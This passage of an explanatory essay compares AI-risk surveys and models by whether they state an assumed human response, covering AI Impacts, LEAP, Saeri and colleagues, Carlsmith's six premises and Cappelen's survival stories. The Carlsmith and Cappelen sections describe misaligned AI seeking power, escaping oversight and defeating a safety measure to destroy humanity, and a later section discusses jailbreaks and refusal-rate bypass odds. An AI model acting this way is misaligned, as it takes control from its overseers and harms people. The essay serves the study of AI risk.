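Ord gave an overall figure partly because he thought that assuming business as usual would exaggerate the danger. Shah recalled that Ord also thought it clearer not to condition on anything, because it is usually uncertain exactly what a condition includes. Readers could not tell, for example, whether Shah's own condition of "no additional effort" meant none at all. But an overall figure still depends on the forecaster's judgement of the response, and nobody else can check that judgement for sleepwalk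 bias.

A single number may also be precise enough for some purposes. Ord said his figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude, and argued that a risk of one in 100 would deserve to be a global priority, just as one in ten would. Irving also disclaimed precision and wanted to draw attention to disagreements that may not be settled in time. Aird thought publishing Ord's estimates would help people see where they disagreed with him.

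These are good reasons to publish an overall figure when the question is whether AI deserves attention at all. But Ord's one-in-ten estimate cannot help a government choose between a treaty and more safety research. Surveys and multi-step models, such as Joseph Carlsmith's, can estimate each step separately. An individual can also give a second number that assumes a specific response, as Shah did.

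## Surveys and models that ask about AI risk under different responses

Researchers can state in a survey question what response to AI risk people should assume. The largest surveys on whether AI will cause human extinction don't do this. Some smaller studies, mostly of less extreme dangers, ask the same people to estimate the risk with and without certain measures. Some philosophers have built models that treat the response as a separate step.

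### What AI Impacts asks AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at major AI conferences four times since 2016. The newest figures here are from the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the 2024 results as "coming soon". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 survey, 15% of those contacted.

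The most general question on extinction was what probability people put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It didn't specify a deadline or what response to the risk to assume, so a researcher who expects a worldwide ban on dangerous AI and one who thinks AI is harmless could both have answered 1%. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

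The survey had three other questions about outcomes this bad, and none specified a response either. One was conditional on somebody building AI that can outperform humans at every task, which is a condition about technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the result for that question, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Across all four questions, the share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%.

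In 2023, 70% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But AI Impacts did not ask how much the risk would fall with more safety research. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The unchanged median could mean that researchers' views had stayed the same, or that researchers had become more worried about the technology and more hopeful about the response.

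Kauk put the general question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' answers. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models' answers probably derive from published human estimates. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. If the answers do derive from published estimates, they repeat figures that were given without stating what response they assumed.

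Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the same question but specified a response, telling people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The 89 respondents were attending a talk by Soares at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range before the talk and the 60% to 80% range afterwards.

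These answers are far above the researchers' 5%, but the added sentence may explain little of the difference. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, so they were probably worried already, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did, when AI had advanced a great deal. The condition is also incomplete, because "external intervention" covers governments but respondents had to decide for themselves how careful the companies would be.

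A fair test would give the sentence to a randomly chosen half of one group. AI Impacts could do this easily, since it already gives different questions to different participants. Random assignment matters because small changes in wording can change answers enormously. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. They gave much lower estimates after seeing examples of unlikely events.

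### The tournament and the expert panel

In the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians as 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% for a group of 15 experts on general existential risk. The question set a deadline, which the general AI Impacts question did not, but neither question specified what response to assume.

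The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now asks such questions regularly. In November 2025 it announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive when the period began. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI will cause one.

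| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The conditions are about technology, but the forecasters also seem to have thought about the response. Many wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The 10% therefore includes each expert's guess about what governments will do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the survey does not give those guesses.

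The conditions may also be evidence about the response. If AI surpasses the best humans by 2030, governments have probably done little to slow it. Some of the fivefold gap between slow and rapid progress could then come from weaker regulation in the rapid scenario rather than from speed itself.

The panel did forecast one response separately. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

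### Twenty-four risks, with and without mitigation

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate risk under two responses. They surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, rating the ones they knew most about, and estimated the probability that each would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

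The experts gave probabilities under two scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario is a current-policy baseline, in which organisations and governments continue what they are doing but take no additional measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
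| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The assumed response affects which risks look most urgent. Under business as usual, centralisation of power and competition have about the same estimated chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, the estimate for competition drops to 7%, below environmental harm at 12% and unemployment and inequality at 11%. A government that expects others to take sensible precautions might therefore set different priorities from one that expects nothing to change.

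Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. They worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence people's answers without meaning much to them. They acknowledge that the experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing by companies, and another a licensing law. The experts also did not say how likely either scenario was, so nobody can calculate an overall risk from their answers.

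The reductions are probably also less informative than they look because anyone who has just given 21% and is then told to assume that people make an effort will naturally give a lower number. Estimates fell for all 24 risks, with the largest falls among the risks with high initial estimates. Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether the experts thought these risks were easier to reduce or had more room to lower their estimates.

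The figures are also much higher than those from the LEAP panel, whose experts gave only a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress. The main reason is presumably that LEAP's definition of catastrophe requires something like 800 million deaths, while the other survey's includes a loss of $100 billion.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

The most specific responses to AI risk are in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of whether AI could help people cause an epidemic. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached one of 13 levels of ability by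 early 2026.

For two of these levels, they also estimated the risk with safeguards. One group of safeguards would require AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. The other would have major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders for anything suspicious. The medians below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

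| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with both groups of safeguards | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of the increase. The 1.5% is for a different ability, so it is not comparable with the 0.4%. An official could learn more from this than from any P(doom), because the question specifies who must do what. The experts seem to have used the interventional "if", since their low figure suggests that they did not treat a screening law as evidence of an earlier attack.

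The design still leaves some of the response unstated. The 1.25% assumes an ability but no particular safeguards, so each expert had to decide which existing precautions would continue, and the figure is not a no-action baseline. The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, so it includes the experts' expectations about both AI and the response. The table also compares medians, and the median expert can differ from one question to the next, so the reduction of 0.85 points may not match what any single expert believed.

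The baseline also soon looked out of date. Most participants had not expected AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts had known this, many would presumably have put the overall risk closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

However, doing well on a virology test is different from helping a novice in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use mid-2025 language models as well as the internet, and removed the biological safeguards from some of those models. About 5.2% of the people with language models completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

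For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the result. Their median prediction was that 27% would succeed with language models and 12% without. After learning the result, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still thought better AI would be dangerous, and their median risk was 0.7% if a later trial found that language models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

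Experts on this subject have underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The trial tested only how much AI adds to the risk, and it used models that newer ones have since surpassed. No comparable test has checked the estimate that safeguards would remove most of that increase. Researchers could test parts of it, for example by placing suspicious orders with DNA companies to see how many they catch.

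### Conditional trees

In a 2024 study of "conditional trees", the Forecasting Research Institute also let AI experts choose the conditions, interviewing them to find events that would greatly change their view of the risk. Superforecasters then estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 if each event happened and if it did not. A tree links several such events, so one branch might combine an AI-caused disaster with a bad government response.

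The researchers ranked the questions by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer. Questions from the interviews that would be settled by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting platforms. This method is good for identifying which events the two sides of the debate should watch, but it is a poor way to estimate what a treaty would achieve, because such rankings favour likely events and the two probabilities for each event are observational.

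### Where human correction enters Carlsmith's model

Surveys usually ask for the total risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead divided the argument for existential risk from AI into six premises. He estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, act towards goals and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
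| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause great damage, such as $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

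Human correction enters mainly at the fifth premise. By then AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and people would have strong reason to shut systems down, fix them or ban them. The 40% is the chance that all these efforts fail. Someone who thought that people would do nothing might put it near 100%, which would raise the total to about 13%.

But the response also affects earlier premises. A law could weaken the incentives in the second premise, and safety research could lower the probability of the third by making aligned systems easier to build. Carlsmith's model shows much more clearly than a single number where a response could help, but it does not specify how much regulation or research its probabilities assume.

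### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four routes:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: people build it, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
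- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes to survival fail. "Destroyed" includes near-extinction and people losing the ability to control their own lives, and the period considered is a few thousand years. The first route needs almost no effort from anyone, a ban requires governments to act, and alignment and oversight depend largely on what developers do.

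To calculate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. One of their imaginary forecasters gives a technical plateau a 10% chance of success, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

If governments became serious about a ban and its chance of success rose to 60%, the total would halve:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 10.8%

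This calculation assumes that the chances for alignment and oversight stay the same. If the people who broke a ban were more reckless than most, and this cut the chance for alignment from 50% to 30%, the total would be 15.1%. The ban would then achieve less than the calculation suggests.

The routes can also interfere with each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful system defeats the safety measure and destroys humanity. This is an extreme case of the preparedness paradox. They suggest planning to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

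Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the risk is at least 5% on fairly cautious assumptions. A forecaster who gives each of the four routes a 50% chance of success gets 6.25%. But the result depends heavily on these chances, and the calculation provides no evidence for them. A 90% chance for each route gives a risk of 0.01%, while a 10% chance gives about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there could be other routes, and a fifth with a 50% chance would halve the risk in each case.

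### How companies assess risk before and after safeguards

AI companies make a related comparison when deciding whether to release a model. They test what the model can do, then consider how much danger remains with their safeguards in place. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) required separate risk ratings before and after mitigation, from low to critical. Companies have since revised their policies. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes an updated Google DeepMind framework with formal thresholds and mitigations for the more dangerous capabilities. It also describes Anthropic's restrictions on using its models in areas such as biology.

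A rating of this kind is narrower than a forecast of catastrophe because it covers only one company's model and safeguards. The risk to the world could stay high if a competitor released a similar model without safeguards.

Measurements of a safeguard are also easy to mistake for measurements of risk. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it claimed that the model refused 98% of bioweapons requests. That need not make the model 98% safer. If someone tried 50 requests, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%. A company would have to estimate how persistent attackers are, and what they could do with an answer, to turn a refusal rate into a probability of harm.

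### Which risks come with a stated response

Three of the six main surveys discussed here state an assumed response.

| Survey | Danger | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | None |
| LEAP, 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity | None |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Companies proceed largely unimpeded |
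| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 24 kinds of risk, at least a million deaths or $100 billion | Two levels, described in general terms |
| Williams and colleagues, 2025 | Epidemic that kills more than 100,000 | Named safeguards |

Six surveys are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, researchers have been most specific about the smallest of these disasters, partly because biological risk has obvious places to intervene. Someone who wants to make a virus may have to order genetic material from a company, and a government can require the company to check the order. Researchers agree much less about what would stop an AI system that people could no longer control.

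But a survey can ask about a measure without assuming that it would work. The LEAP panel's question about release restrictions was precise enough for the organisers to rule that the American order of June 2026 did not count. The organisers could ask the same experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe if governments imposed such a restriction by 2030, and if they did not.
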